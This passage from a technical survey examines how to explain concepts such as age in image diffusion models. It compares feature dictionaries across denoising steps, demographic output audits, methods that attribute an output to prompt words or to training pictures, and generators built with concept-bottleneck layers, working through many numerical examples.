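A comparison on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels, included a TIDE-style dictionary. With five features, ReSAE identified the step at which the label was switched in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for the TIDE-style dictionary and 33% for guessing. But the size of the change alone, measured in the TIDE-style dictionary, gave the right step in 90% of cases, and when size was removed, ReSAE with five features no longer had a clear lead. This test is therefore less convincing evidence that the features themselves encode when the switch occurred.

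ReSAE shows when a change happens better than it shows what the change is. Five features identified the kind of edit, such as a change of colour or of object, no better than chance. Of eight late features selected by a fixed rule, only one was most active on images that shared an object (necklaces on display busts), and six were active mostly along the edge of the image. An early feature and a middle one were easier to name because they were most active on images of women and house fronts, respectively. Yeung and colleagues leave open what the features mean and what causal role they play. In the example of the old person, ReSAE might show that the face changed at the third transition, but someone would still have to establish that the change was in age.

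### Defining a concept by a contrast

It is also possible to follow a concept without any dictionary. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, give the denoiser the same noisy state twice, once with the target condition and once with a reference condition that differs only in the concept, and subtract the activations:

R(t) = H(x_t, t, target) − H(x_t, t, reference)

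The concept is then whatever this contrast produces at each step, and its signature is the strength of R and the direction in which R changes between steps. Only the two conditions have to stay the same over time, so features don't need to be matched across steps.

Zhang and colleagues use these signatures to find training images related to a concept in a generated picture. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs that each have a narrow and a broad category label. With a signature that used only the concept's strength, the top five results matched the broad category 13.7% of the time. Adding the direction of change raised this to 31.6%, and the full method reached 50.6%. The way a concept changes over time therefore contains information that its strength alone does not.

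But these scores measure only whether the retrieved images share the concept. They don't test whether removing the features would change what the model draws, and Zhang and colleagues leave stronger causal tests to future work. Like the weight scores of Nguyen and colleagues, the contrast also measures how the network responds to the word "old", which our prompt didn't contain.

### Can one explain a generator without a trajectory?

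SDXL Turbo can generate an image in one step, and Surkov and colleagues explained parts of that computation with sparse features. If their explanation is satisfactory, then explaining a generator doesn't always require following features across steps, though it may for models that use many steps.

Some evidence suggests that there is less need to follow features across steps, even in many-step models. The dictionaries that Surkov and colleagues trained on one-step generation continued to explain much of the variance throughout the four steps of SDXL Turbo and the 20 steps of ordinary Stable Diffusion XL. In the longer runs, the set of active features soon stabilised and then changed little between neighbouring steps. Other researchers had seen many-step models form layout first, then content, then material and style. Surkov and colleagues point out that SDXL Turbo goes through a similar sequence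 from block to block within a single step.

The number of steps is also partly up to the person who runs the model. In *Three Creates All*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained good pictures from diffusion models in three to six steps without changing the models' weights. They adjusted only the signals that indicate the current step to each layer, which typically have less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model. An explanation that refers to "step 30 of 50" therefore describes one way of using weights that can also work with far fewer steps.

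Steering experiments suggest the same conclusion. Yeung and colleagues tested a dictionary trained only on the first of their six moments and reused at the other five. When both methods distorted pictures equally, this dictionary moved them somewhat less towards a new prompt than ReSAE did, but the difference was within the margin of error.

High explained variance at later steps is a weak test of a dictionary, because most of an activation persists from earlier steps. In the comparison by Yeung and colleagues, the dictionary shared by all steps explained 53% of the variance of the activations but only 20% of the variance of the residuals, so a dictionary can describe each step fairly well and still miss most of what that step adds. Persistence could also explain why the active features are stable. A feature that stays active doesn't necessarily keep the same effect, since a cartoon feature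 changes the layout in early steps and the style in middle steps.

Cai and colleagues tuned the signals in their shortened runs so that each run would pass through the same states as a run with many steps. When they varied the step signal to find the value that best matched the long run, the best value differed between layers. This makes the step number a questionable label for the state of the whole network, but it supports the idea that there is a sequence of events to describe.

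A one-step model also behaves differently from the original model. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that distillation, the training that produces few-step models from ordinary ones, makes the pictures less varied. *SliderSpace* (2025), a method that found 64 meaningful directions in a four-step version of Stable Diffusion XL, recommends taking example pictures from the original model when the distilled one shows too little variety. If old people appear in 30% of the original model's pictures and 5% of the distilled model's, an explanation of the distilled model doesn't account for the original, even if both contain the same feature for white hair.

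Few-step generators show that explaining a generated picture doesn't always mean describing a denoising trajectory. In a one-step model, we can ask which block made a face old instead of when it became old, and a list of features by block can answer that. But if a model does have a trajectory, an explanation still has to describe it. Surkov and colleagues expect that larger models with more steps will need methods that connect features across steps. This need is clearest when the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. For example, the noise added at the fifteenth step may have made an ambiguous face old, and neither the starting noise nor the features active at the first step would contain that cause.

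## Concepts as attributes of the outputs

Most people who use an image generator never see its activations or noisy states. Someone who asks for "a photo of a person" and gets an old person may want to know how often that happens, and whether the wording or the training pictures contributed to it. If explanations should answer questions like these, they should explain an attribute of the finished pictures, such as the person's age.

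### Shares and contrasts

The basic quantity is the probability that a picture has attribute a when the prompt is p:

P(a | p) = average of J_a(x) over the pictures x that the model generates from p

J_a(x) is 1 if picture x has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The average runs over the random noise, so one estimates it by generating many pictures and counting. The contrast between two prompts is

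Δ = P(a | p′) − P(a | p)

Suppose someone generates 1,000 pictures from "a photo of a person" and 1,000 from "a photo of a tired person", and an age classifier labels 270 of the first set and 440 of the second as old. For an observed share q among n pictures, the 95% confidence interval is roughly q ± 1.96·√(q(1 − q)/n), which gives 24.2–29.8% for the first set and 40.9–47.1% for the second. The difference between the two shares is 17 ± 4.1 percentage points.

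These intervals cover only the luck of the draw, and the judge also makes mistakes. Say it finds 95% of the old people (s = 0.95) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (f = 0.10). If the true share is r, the judge labels a share q = s·r + f·(1 − r) as old. Solving for r gives

r = (q − f)/(s − f)

| Prompt | Labelled old | Corrected share | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a person" | 27% | 0.17/0.85 = 20% | 16.8–23.2% |
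| "a photo of a tired person" | 44% | 0.34/0.85 = 40% | 36.4–43.6% |

The corrected contrast is 20 points rather than 17. In practice the intervals would be wider, because s and f are estimated from a limited number of hand-labelled pictures.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both prompts, which is doubtful here because tired people tend to look older. If the judge wrongly flags 20% of the younger tired faces, the second share is 32% and the contrast shrinks to 12 points. If it wrongly flags 31% of them, the true share is 20% for both prompts and the word "tired" has no effect on age.

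This judge also overcounts rare attributes. If only 2% of the people pictured are old, it labels 11.7% as old, and 84% of those labels are wrong.

### What audits have found about age

An audit generates many pictures from chosen prompts and measures their attributes. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) is the audit closest to our question. It tested eight publicly available diffusion models with the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing" and six variants, each with a different emotion word before "person". Each model generated 1,000 faces per prompt, 56,000 in total, and the FairFace classifier estimated the age, gender and race of each face. The table gives the average share of faces in each age group with and without one of those emotion words. Its last row is calculated by subtraction.

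| Estimated age | No emotion word | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 80.3% | 40.4% |
| 40–59 | 7.5% | 53.8% |
| All other ages | 12.2% | 5.8% |

Whether "angry" produces old people depends on what counts as old. If it means 40 or over, the word raises the share of old people to at least 53.8%. If it means 60 or over, the share with "angry" is at most 5.8% and may be lower than without the word.

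Wei and colleagues compare whole distributions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For these three rows it is (39.9 + 46.3 + 6.4)/2 = 46.3 points, so 46.3% of the pictures would have to change group to turn one column into the other. The distance from the neutral prompt, averaged over all models and over age, gender and race, ranged from 0.17 for "happy" to 0.48 for "angry".

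How surprising it is to get an old person from the neutral prompt depends on the model. FairFace classified 21.5% of the people drawn by FLUX as 40 or over, but none of those drawn by SANA. In a smaller check on automated judges, participants in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) also mostly placed generated people in younger age brackets.

FairFace is fairly weak at estimating age. Its accuracy averaged 73% on three sets of real photographs, though most errors were between neighbouring age groups. Wei and colleagues also tested whether emotional expressions affect its estimates, using generated faces whose prompts specified an age, and found that the confusions stayed small for every emotion. This is reassuring about the problem with tired faces, but the correct ages were taken from the prompts, so the result depends on the models having drawn the ages specified. The audit also replaced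 pictures in which the software found no face. Prompts for fearful people had the most pictures replaced, because several models often drew people covering their faces with their hands.

### Choosing what to count

An audit can miss a pattern because nobody chose to count it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew people under 40 in 97.4% of neutral pictures, women in 17.2% and Black people in 13.9%. If these attributes were independent, young Black women would appear in 0.974 · 0.172 · 0.139 = 2.3% of the pictures, but the observed share was 0.6%. Counting each attribute separately would not reveal this gap. The classifier used to label the pictures also limits what an audit can detect. Wei and colleagues merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one category because FairFace was unreliable at telling some of these groups apart, so their audit can't detect shifts within that category.

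The choice of prompts also affects which attributes appear in the outputs. Kolors, a Chinese model, drew women in 46.2% of pictures when prompted in English and 0.3% when prompted in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt was gender-neutral.

According to the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), automated audits concentrate on gender and on race or skin tone. Many treat equal representation as the goal without justifying it. A group's share of the images can only be "too high" relative to some reference, such as the world population, the population of one country or the training data, and the choice of reference can change the result for the same images.

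Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, tried to avoid fixing the list of concepts in advance. Their method, Concept2Concept, generates pictures from a set of prompts and uses an open-vocabulary object detector to name and locate the concepts in them. It then computes how often each concept appears, how often pairs appear together, and how much each concept depends on the prompt. It measures this dependence by dividing the standard deviation of a concept's share across prompts by its average share. In the invented example, "old" has corrected shares of 20% and 40%, so its score is 10/30 = 0.33. If glasses appeared in 30% of the pictures from each prompt, their score would be 0.

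One test combined "young", "middle-aged" and "old" with three near-synonyms for running. Women appeared in roughly 60% of the pictures of people "jogging", while men appeared in about 80% of those of people "running". Nearly every picture that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated for "a person with a disability" included a wheelchair. The open vocabulary also exposed errors that few people would have thought to look for, such as pictures for "turnstile" in a synthetic version of ImageNet that showed a band of that name instead of a gate.

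Even with an open vocabulary, the concepts found depend on the detector. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran five detectors on about 3,000 pictures and got different concepts from each, even from two that started with the same captions. They also tried to reproduce two earlier studies of how often women appear in pictures of various professions. They found 28% where the first study had reported 31%, but only 20% where the second had reported 32%, probably because many of the pictures contained no detectable person. Object detectors also largely miss artistic style, since it isn't confined to one part of a picture.

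### Comparing models with different designs

Counting attributes in a model's outputs requires no access to the network. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) audited two commercial systems whose internals are not public, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. Each system generated 400 pictures from each of four prompts, including "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people from both systems looked white, but Gemini drew mostly women and GPT mostly men.

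The same measurement also works across very different architectures. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) used one set of prompts on 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Midjourney v8 and GPT Image 2, and collected 51,300 pictures. Comparing these systems through their features would be hard, because a dictionary trained on one network's activations doesn't apply to another's, and outsiders can't train one for a closed system.

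The main set of prompts combines 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations, so the total number of pictures is large, but each system produces only five per combination. If one of those five people looks old, the 95% interval for the true share of old-looking people runs from about 1% to 72%. The design therefore suits comparisons that pool many combinations, such as one system against another.

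### Concepts that generators omit or overproduce

Researchers can also compare generated pictures with real ones that have the same captions. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) gave four generators the captions of 10,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a web collection used to train many open models. They processed both the real and the generated pictures with a separate vision network, DINOv2, and decomposed its activations with a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. The features therefore describe the finished pictures and not the generators, although other researchers apply the same tool to denoisers.

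For each feature k, they compare its average activation in the two sets:

δ(k) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u = average in generated pictures − average in real pictures

A δ of 0.5 means no difference. In the paper's terms, a concept is suppressed when δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated when it is above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to a difference, u, of about 2.2 in either direction. For example, if a feature averages 3 in real pictures and 0.5 in generated ones, u is −2.5 and δ is 0.08, so the concept is suppressed.

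This score depends on both how often and how strongly a feature activates. A feature that is active in 1% of real pictures with a strength of 10 averages only 0.1. If the generator never produced that concept, δ would be 0.475, which looks like almost no difference. Even so, Bohacek and colleagues found larger discrepancies for rare concepts than for common ones. This suggests that generators learn rare concepts poorly, although the researchers measured rarity in their sample of 10,000 pictures and didn't experiment with changing the training data.

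Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and the shadows under animals. The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated strongly with those of version 2.1 (0.82) but much less with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Some omissions were thus common to all four generators, while others were specific to particular models, such as Kandinsky's failure to draw a pan that the other three drew.

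For age, this method could show whether a generator draws old people more often than they appear in real pictures with the same captions. This works only if DINOv2 represents age well, because the comparison misses any concept that the vision network misses. Vague captions also cause some of the differences between generated and real pictures. If a caption doesn't mention that the person in the photograph is 80, the generator doesn't receive that information.

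### Which words of the prompt matter

Contrasts between two prompts become tedious when a prompt has many words. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, automates them with a method called gSMILE, which needs only the ability to run the model:

1. Alter the prompt in many ways, for example by leaving out words, and run the model on each version.
2. Measure how far the outputs move from the original ones. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another.
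3. Give more weight to versions that are close to the original prompt.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the movement from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its influence.

Dehghani applied gSMILE to language models and to systems that edit a picture according to an instruction. When the instruction was "Transform the weather to make it snowing", only the versions of the instruction that kept the word "snowing" led to snowy scenes.

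A Wasserstein distance has no direction, so a large coefficient shows that a word changes the picture but not that it changes the person's age. To explain age, one could replace the distance with the share of generated images that show an old person. Suppose this share is 40% for "a tired person in a garden", 20% without "tired", 38% without "in a garden", and 18% without either. The regression then assigns 20 percentage points to "tired" and 2 to "in a garden", and fits all four numbers exactly.

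The regression fits less well when one word's effect depends on another. Suppose "a person in a rocking chair" gives 40%, and dropping "rocking", "chair" or both gives 20%. If the four prompts are weighted equally, the regression assigns 10 points to each word, although dropping either one from the full prompt lowers the share by 20 points. Dropping words also creates prompts that nobody would type, such as "a person in a rocking", and the model's response to those may be poor evidence of how it responds to ordinary prompts.

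### Which training pictures matter

The cause of an attribute may lie in the training data, and many methods estimate how much each training picture contributed to an output. They usually consider the whole output, so for a pencil drawing of Pikachu they may return other pencil drawings. Park, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-TRAK*, ask which training pictures contributed to one concept in it. Their definition of a concept's presence is the same kind of average as P(a | p), but estimating the contributions requires the network's weights. For training picture i, the score is

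I(i, a) = g_aᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_i

The vector g_i describes how learning from picture i would change each weight, and g_a describes which changes would make the concept more likely. H measures the curvature of the training error, which corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. In a toy network with two weights, where H is the identity and g_a = (1, 0), a photograph of an old man with g_i = (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8, and a photograph of a beach with g_i = (0, 1) scores 0.

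Park, Lai and colleagues isolate the concept by comparing the denoiser's noise estimates for two prompts, such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". For each training picture, they use the change that would bring the predicted clean image closer to that picture. They rescale the gradients at every denoising step to length 1 so that no step dominates the total.

Testing such a method requires knowing where a concept came from. The tests used one model trained on coloured shapes without red triangles and another trained on celebrity faces without smiling men in glasses. Both models could still generate the missing combinations. The table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring training pictures that contained the concept.

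| Picture to explain | Concept-TRAK | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, combination in the training data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapes, combination missing | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Faces, combination in the training data | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Faces, combination missing | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The advantage is clear only for new combinations, where no training picture resembles the output as a whole. When the researchers averaged over 256 generated faces instead of explaining one, two earlier methods also scored 1.00. Common concepts also make the test easy, because if half of the training faces smile, a random selection scores about 0.5 for smiling.

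The score on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a pool of 100,000 training pictures, was 0.93 for cats, 0.66 for tigers and 0.19 for jaguars. The method sometimes retrieved pictures of tigers for a jaguar. The model may have learned jaguars partly from tigers, as the researchers suggest, or the method may have failed. The score can't distinguish these two explanations because it measures only whether a retrieved picture shows the concept.

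A stronger test would remove the highest-scoring pictures, retrain the model and see whether the concept disappears. Park, Lai and colleagues didn't do this because it often takes 64 or more retrained models, and even then it might not work for a common attribute. If more than half of the faces have an attribute, removing the most influential half of the data still leaves many examples from which the model can learn it. There may be no small set of photographs whose removal would stop the model from drawing something as common as old people. The red triangles also support this, since the model drew them without having seen any.

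The experiments focus on concepts that appear in the prompt or as a class label, and in our case "old" did neither. The paper also describes a version that uses a classifier instead of the prompt comparison, so an age classifier could supply g_a for the old face.

### Resemblance to training examples

Prototype methods are simpler. They explain a picture by pointing to typical pieces of training pictures that it resembles. Dey and Saikia (2026), in *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images and analysed its outputs with three prototype networks, originally designed for classifiers. Each network stores m prototypes, which are vectors that represent patches of real scans. It compares every patch of a generated scan with each prototype and converts the best matches into influence scores N_j that add up to 1. The overall measure,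 which they call faithfulness, is

F(x) = (1/m) · Σ N_j · corr(p_j, x)

where corr(p_j, x) is the correlation between prototype j and the matching region. The three networks scored 0.1534, 0.1420 and 0.0965, and Dey and Saikia conclude that the first gives the most reliable explanations.

These scores are hard to interpret. Since the N_j add up to 1 and no correlation exceeds 1, F can't exceed 1/m, so a perfect match with ten prototypes would score 0.1. Scores from networks with different numbers of prototypes therefore aren't comparable. The highest reported score is possible only with six prototypes or fewer, unless the calculation differed from the formula.

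More importantly, F doesn't depend on how the diffusion model works. A real scan with the same pixels would get the same score. F measures resemblance, which can be useful to a radiologist who wants to see similar real cases. But it doesn't test whether the matching scans contributed to the output, so it doesn't measure faithfulness in the usual sense.

### Description or explanation?

Some would say that counting attributes only describes what needs explaining. Balestrio calls the aim of the audit "descriptive and diagnostic", and Wei and colleagues say that their own audit doesn't establish how training decisions lead to the outputs.

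The objection is strong when the only evidence is a single frequency. Two services could each draw an old person for 30% of requests for "a photo of a person". In one, the starting noise determines the person's age, while the other secretly adds "old" to 30% of prompts before the model receives them. Reducing the share of old people would mean changing the model in the first service, but only deleting a line of code in the second. Testing more prompts might distinguish the two services, for example if the second also adds "old" to "a photo of a baby". But no prompt would distinguish the rotated generators in the proof by Locatello and colleagues.

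A contrast between prompts supports a causal claim. The experimenter chooses the prompt, and the noise is random and independent of that choice, as in a randomised trial. Apart from sampling and judging errors, a difference in the share of outputs with an attribute is therefore an effect of the wording. For example, "angry" causes these models to draw more middle-aged people, although how it does so is unknown. Many ordinary explanations also identify a cause without its mechanism, as when people knew that smoking causes cancer before they knew how.

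Contrasts even constrain what one can say about individual pictures. Faces aged 40–59 made up 53.8% of the pictures with "angry" and 7.5% of those without an emotion word. If every picture were generated with both prompts from the same noise, at most 7.5% of the noise samples would give a middle-aged face both times, so at least 53.8 − 7.5 = 46.3% would give one only with "angry". So if the judge is right, at least 46.3/53.8 = 86% of the middle-aged faces generated with "angry" would not have been middle-aged without the word.

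The same reasoning helps less with "a photo of a person", because there is no extra word to remove. One can compare "photo" with "portrait" or "person" with "someone", but if the shares barely change, the wording doesn't explain the person's age. That leaves the noise and everything the model learned as possible explanations. An output study can measure how often the noise leads to an old person, but it can't identify what in the noise mattered.

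Causal claims about training data need the same kind of intervention, but have less evidence behind them. Wei and colleagues cite research by Girrbach and colleagues in which the attributes that occur together in training data predicted a substantial part of the bias in diffusion models. This makes the data a likely cause of the link between anger and age, but the evidence is still correlational. A direct test would be to train a model on data in which angry people are no older than others and run the same prompts again.

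## Generators built with a concept layer

A concept bottleneck classifier first computes a value for each concept on a fixed list, such as "beak" or "red wings", and then predicts the label from those values. A person can read the values behind the label "parrot" and change one to see whether the label changes. However, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that training requires costly concept labels for every image.

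A generator with a concept layer would compute a value for "old" as one of the steps that produce the picture, so nobody would have to search its activations for age afterwards. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) inserted such a layer into GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models. In diffusion models, they placed it after the middle block of the U-Net.

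A few dozen concepts may be enough to identify a bird, but they don't carry enough information to generate an image of one. Ismail and colleagues therefore add an unnamed channel to the concept layer for the remaining information. This channel makes it possible to generate the images, but it also weakens the claim that the named concepts explain them.

### Tracing "old" through the layer

For each concept i, a small network turns the incoming activation h into two vectors, w_i⁺ for "present" and w_i⁻ for "absent". A classifier reads both and outputs the probability ĉ_i that the concept is present. The layer then passes on a mixture:

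w_i = ĉ_i · w_i⁺ + (1 − ĉ_i) · w_i⁻

Here is an invented example with two numbers per vector:

1. For "old", the network computes w⁺ = (2, 1) and w⁻ = (−3, 1).
2. The classifier outputs ĉ = 0.8.
3. The mixture is 0.8 · (2, 1) + 0.2 · (−3, 1) = (1, 1).
4. The layer joins this vector end to end with those of the other concepts and the unnamed channel, say (−4, 4), and the rest of the generator draws the picture from them.

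Replacing 0.8 with 0 to make the person young changes the "old" vector that the layer passes on from (1, 1) to (−3, 1). Suppose the next layer adds the first number of the "old" vector to the second number of the unnamed one, and draws wrinkles if the sum is positive. The sum falls from 1 + 4 = 5 to −3 + 4 = 1, so the person still has wrinkles even though "old" is now 0.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

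L = L_task + α · L_con + β · L_orth

L_task is the generator's usual objective, such as the denoising error. L_con penalises wrong concept probabilities. For a training picture of an old person, L_con is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if ĉ = 0.8 and 1.61 if ĉ = 0.2. L_orth is the average absolute cosine between the unnamed vector and each concept's vector. It is meant to stop the unnamed channel from duplicating the named concepts. In the example, the cosine for "old" is zero because (1, 1) and (−4, 4) are perpendicular, yet the unnamed channel still adds wrinkles. The next layer has separate weights for each vector, so perpendicular vectors can carry the same information.

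Under the formula, a concept's probability doesn't show how important the concept is to a picture, although Ismail and colleagues treat the concepts with the highest probabilities as the most important. A concept with ĉ = 0 still contributes w⁻ at full strength, and if w⁺ and w⁻ are equal, the probability makes no difference. Measuring how much a concept's value matters requires changing it and comparing the pictures.

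### How often changing a value works

Ismail and colleagues ran that test. For each concept, they collected 1,000 generated pictures that a classifier judged to lack it, switched the concept on, and counted how often the classifier then found it. The table compares their success rate on celebrity faces with that of the best standard method for generating pictures with chosen attributes.

| Generator | 8 concepts, standard method | 8 concepts, concept layer | 40 concepts, standard method | 40 concepts, concept layer |
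|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 9.2 | 25.6 | 2.9 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion model | 7.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.9 | 16.3 | 5.3 | 15.5 |

The concept layer clearly did better, especially with many concepts, and barely affected image quality (the diffusion model's FID rose from 9.1 to 9.3). But in the diffusion model, switching a concept on failed about 86% of the time. The GAN's average also covers a wide range, from 53.7% for "male" to 8.2% for an open mouth, where one standard method reached 13.5%.

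Ismail and colleagues changed "male" and "smiling" in 50 random samples from the variational autoencoder and judged by eye that the pictures matched the new values 87% of the time. The classifier-based success rates for the same two concepts were much lower, at 14.3% and 19.4%. Part of the gap may arise because random samples can already have the requested attribute, and the classifier-based test excludes those pictures.

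### Adding the layer to a trained generator

Training a generator from scratch with a concept layer takes a lot of compute. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni et al., 2025) describes two ways to add concepts to a GAN or diffusion model that is already trained. The first, a concept-bottleneck autoencoder, converts an activation into concept values and an unnamed vector, then rebuilds the activation from them. The second, a concept controller, predicts the concepts from the activation without rebuilding it. To change a concept, the controller adjusts the activation along the gradient of the prediction until the prediction matches the target.

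Kulkarni and colleagues report that steerability, or how often a changed concept value shows up in the picture, improved by about 25% on average over earlier work, and that training was 4 to 15 times faster. The autoencoder's images had a worse FID than those of Ismail and colleagues' models. Kulkarni and colleagues also didn't measure changes in other attributes, so an edit to "young" could count as a success even if the face lost its glasses.

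Only the autoencoder makes concepts part of the computation. With the controller, the picture doesn't depend on the predicted value for "old" unless someone intervenes, so the prediction shows that age can be read from the activation, but not that the generator uses it. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), which applies both kinds of concept layer to molecules, notes that the search for a new activation resembles an adversarial attack. The search can in principle lower the predicted value for "old" without making the face any younger.

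Neither kind of layer fully explains a picture that an ordinary generator has already made. Retraining the generator with a concept layer produces a different model. The autoencoder does not change the generator's weights, but it replaces an activation with an imperfect copy. If the original activation produces a picture of an old person and the copy produces a picture of a young one, the concept values explain only the second picture.

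### Language models with a concept layer

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes a model that writes proteins as sequences of amino acids. Its concept layer controls properties of the whole sequence, though the model still generates one token at a time. The model also has a part that isn't tied to named concepts, because known concepts alone cannot capture such a large space of outputs. For ordinary text, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its model comes within one percentage point of a version of Llama 3 8B trained to detect concepts, and generates text about as predictable as an ordinary model's. One example steers the model between world, sport, business and technology news.

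Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, went from a few news topics to more than 33,000 concepts. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Just before the output layer, it splits the activation into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of fixed vectors for the named concepts, û is the same for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns itself, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of any token y splits exactly into three contributions, where W_y is the token's vector in the output layer:

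score(y) = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

If the model writes "elderly", one can list how much each concept added to that word's score, with at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token. These contributions add up exactly to the score, but they cover only this last step and don't explain why earlier layers activated the concept "ageing".

Any loss in quality from the concept layer is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%, but were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer, and conclude that it shifts the scaling trend by a small, fixed amount rather than causing a growing loss in quality.

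These fits are loose. For autoregressive models, they predict that the loss approaches 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it, which would mean that the layer eventually improves the model, but the uncertainty intervals overlap. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper trend partly to the fixed concept list, which accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Measuring the layer's effect on performance directly would require comparing Steerling-8B with a model of the same size trained on the same data without the layer.

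Building concepts into the model's computation did not by itself make them controllable. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues added the concepts' vectors to the hidden layers. A language model rated the steered texts on a scale from 0 to 2, giving them 1.07 for the presence of the concept and 0.97 for fluency. Putting the concept's description in the prompt instead gave a better combination, 0.91 and 1.59. They found that steering worked poorly because the model's training had never included such vector additions. After they ran short extra training phases that rewarded the model for responding to these additions, the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06.

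### What a concept value can hide

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose a layer learns to output 0.83 for old people with hats and 0.87 for old people without them. Both values correctly indicate "old", but the rest of the generator can use the difference to determine whether to draw a hat. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the output can be computed exactly, but its name describes only part of what it encodes.

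Two common remedies for leakage are to train the concept predictor separately from the rest of the network and to round the concept values to 0 or 1. Rounding 0.83 and 0.87 to 1 removes the information about the hat from those values, but it wouldn't be enough in the design by Ismail and colleagues, because the vectors w⁺ and w⁻ also depend on the incoming activation. In the worked example, the second number is 1 in both vectors. If it were 1 in both with a hat and 5 in both without one, it would carry information about the hat whatever the value of "old". Steerling-8B leaves less room for leakage because each named concept has one fixed vector, and only its strength varies.

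*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the direction of prediction in training. Standard models predict a concept, such as age, from its internal representation. This ensures that the representation contains information about age but doesn't keep other information out. The paper's alternative, the Minimal CBM, predicts the representation from the concept. If the representation of "old" is 3.2 with a hat and 2.8 without one, the best prediction from "old" alone is 3.0, which is off by 0.2 in both cases. Training therefore discourages the representation from varying with the hat.

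To address leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted concept values with the correct labels during training, so that the network couldn't rely on extra information in its predictions. They did this always at first, half the time by the end of the main run, and never by the end of the next phase. By the same reasoning, leakage can return once the model uses only its own predictions.

### How much the unnamed channel does

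Removing the unnamed channel can make the generator worse. When Ismail and colleagues removed it from a GAN, the FID rose to 44.1 and the success rate of interventions fell from 25.6% to 16.5%. Without L_orth, the success rate fell to 19.9%, so that loss helps even though it can't rule out duplication.

*CoCo-Bot* (2025) argues that unnamed channels limit interpretability, so it sends everything through explicit concepts. This makes the explanation formally complete, but eight yes-or-no concepts allow only 256 combinations. All other differences between pictures must come from random sampling or from extra information in the concept values, which would again be leakage.

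Kulkarni and colleagues found that their unnamed vector encoded attributes such as sunglasses and earrings. This is harmless if those attributes are missing from the list of named concepts. But the vector might also encode the old person's wrinkles or white hair. One could test this directly by holding the named values fixed, swapping in the unnamed vector from a picture of a young person, and seeing whether the apparent age changes.

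For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each token's score comes from concepts:

concept contribution = (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y|) / (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y|)

The measure averages 0.876 before instruction tuning, but it counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contribute 0.4, the unnamed ones 6.6 and the remainder (ε) 1, the measure is 7/8 = 0.875, although the named concepts account for only 5% of the total. Dropping ε would raise the measure to 1 without making any more concepts understandable. Madsen and colleagues kept ε because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

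Madsen and colleagues also penalise correlation between k̂ and û across tokens. This catches duplication that the cosine loss misses, such as an unnamed value that rises whenever "old" does, but it does not detect nonlinear relations. For example, if a named value is equally often −1, 0 and 1, and an unnamed value is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second. They reply that their attributions need only linear independence, because the layer and the output scores simply add contributions. Their measure of dependence fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second training phase, so some overlap remained.

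### Who supplies the labels and the list

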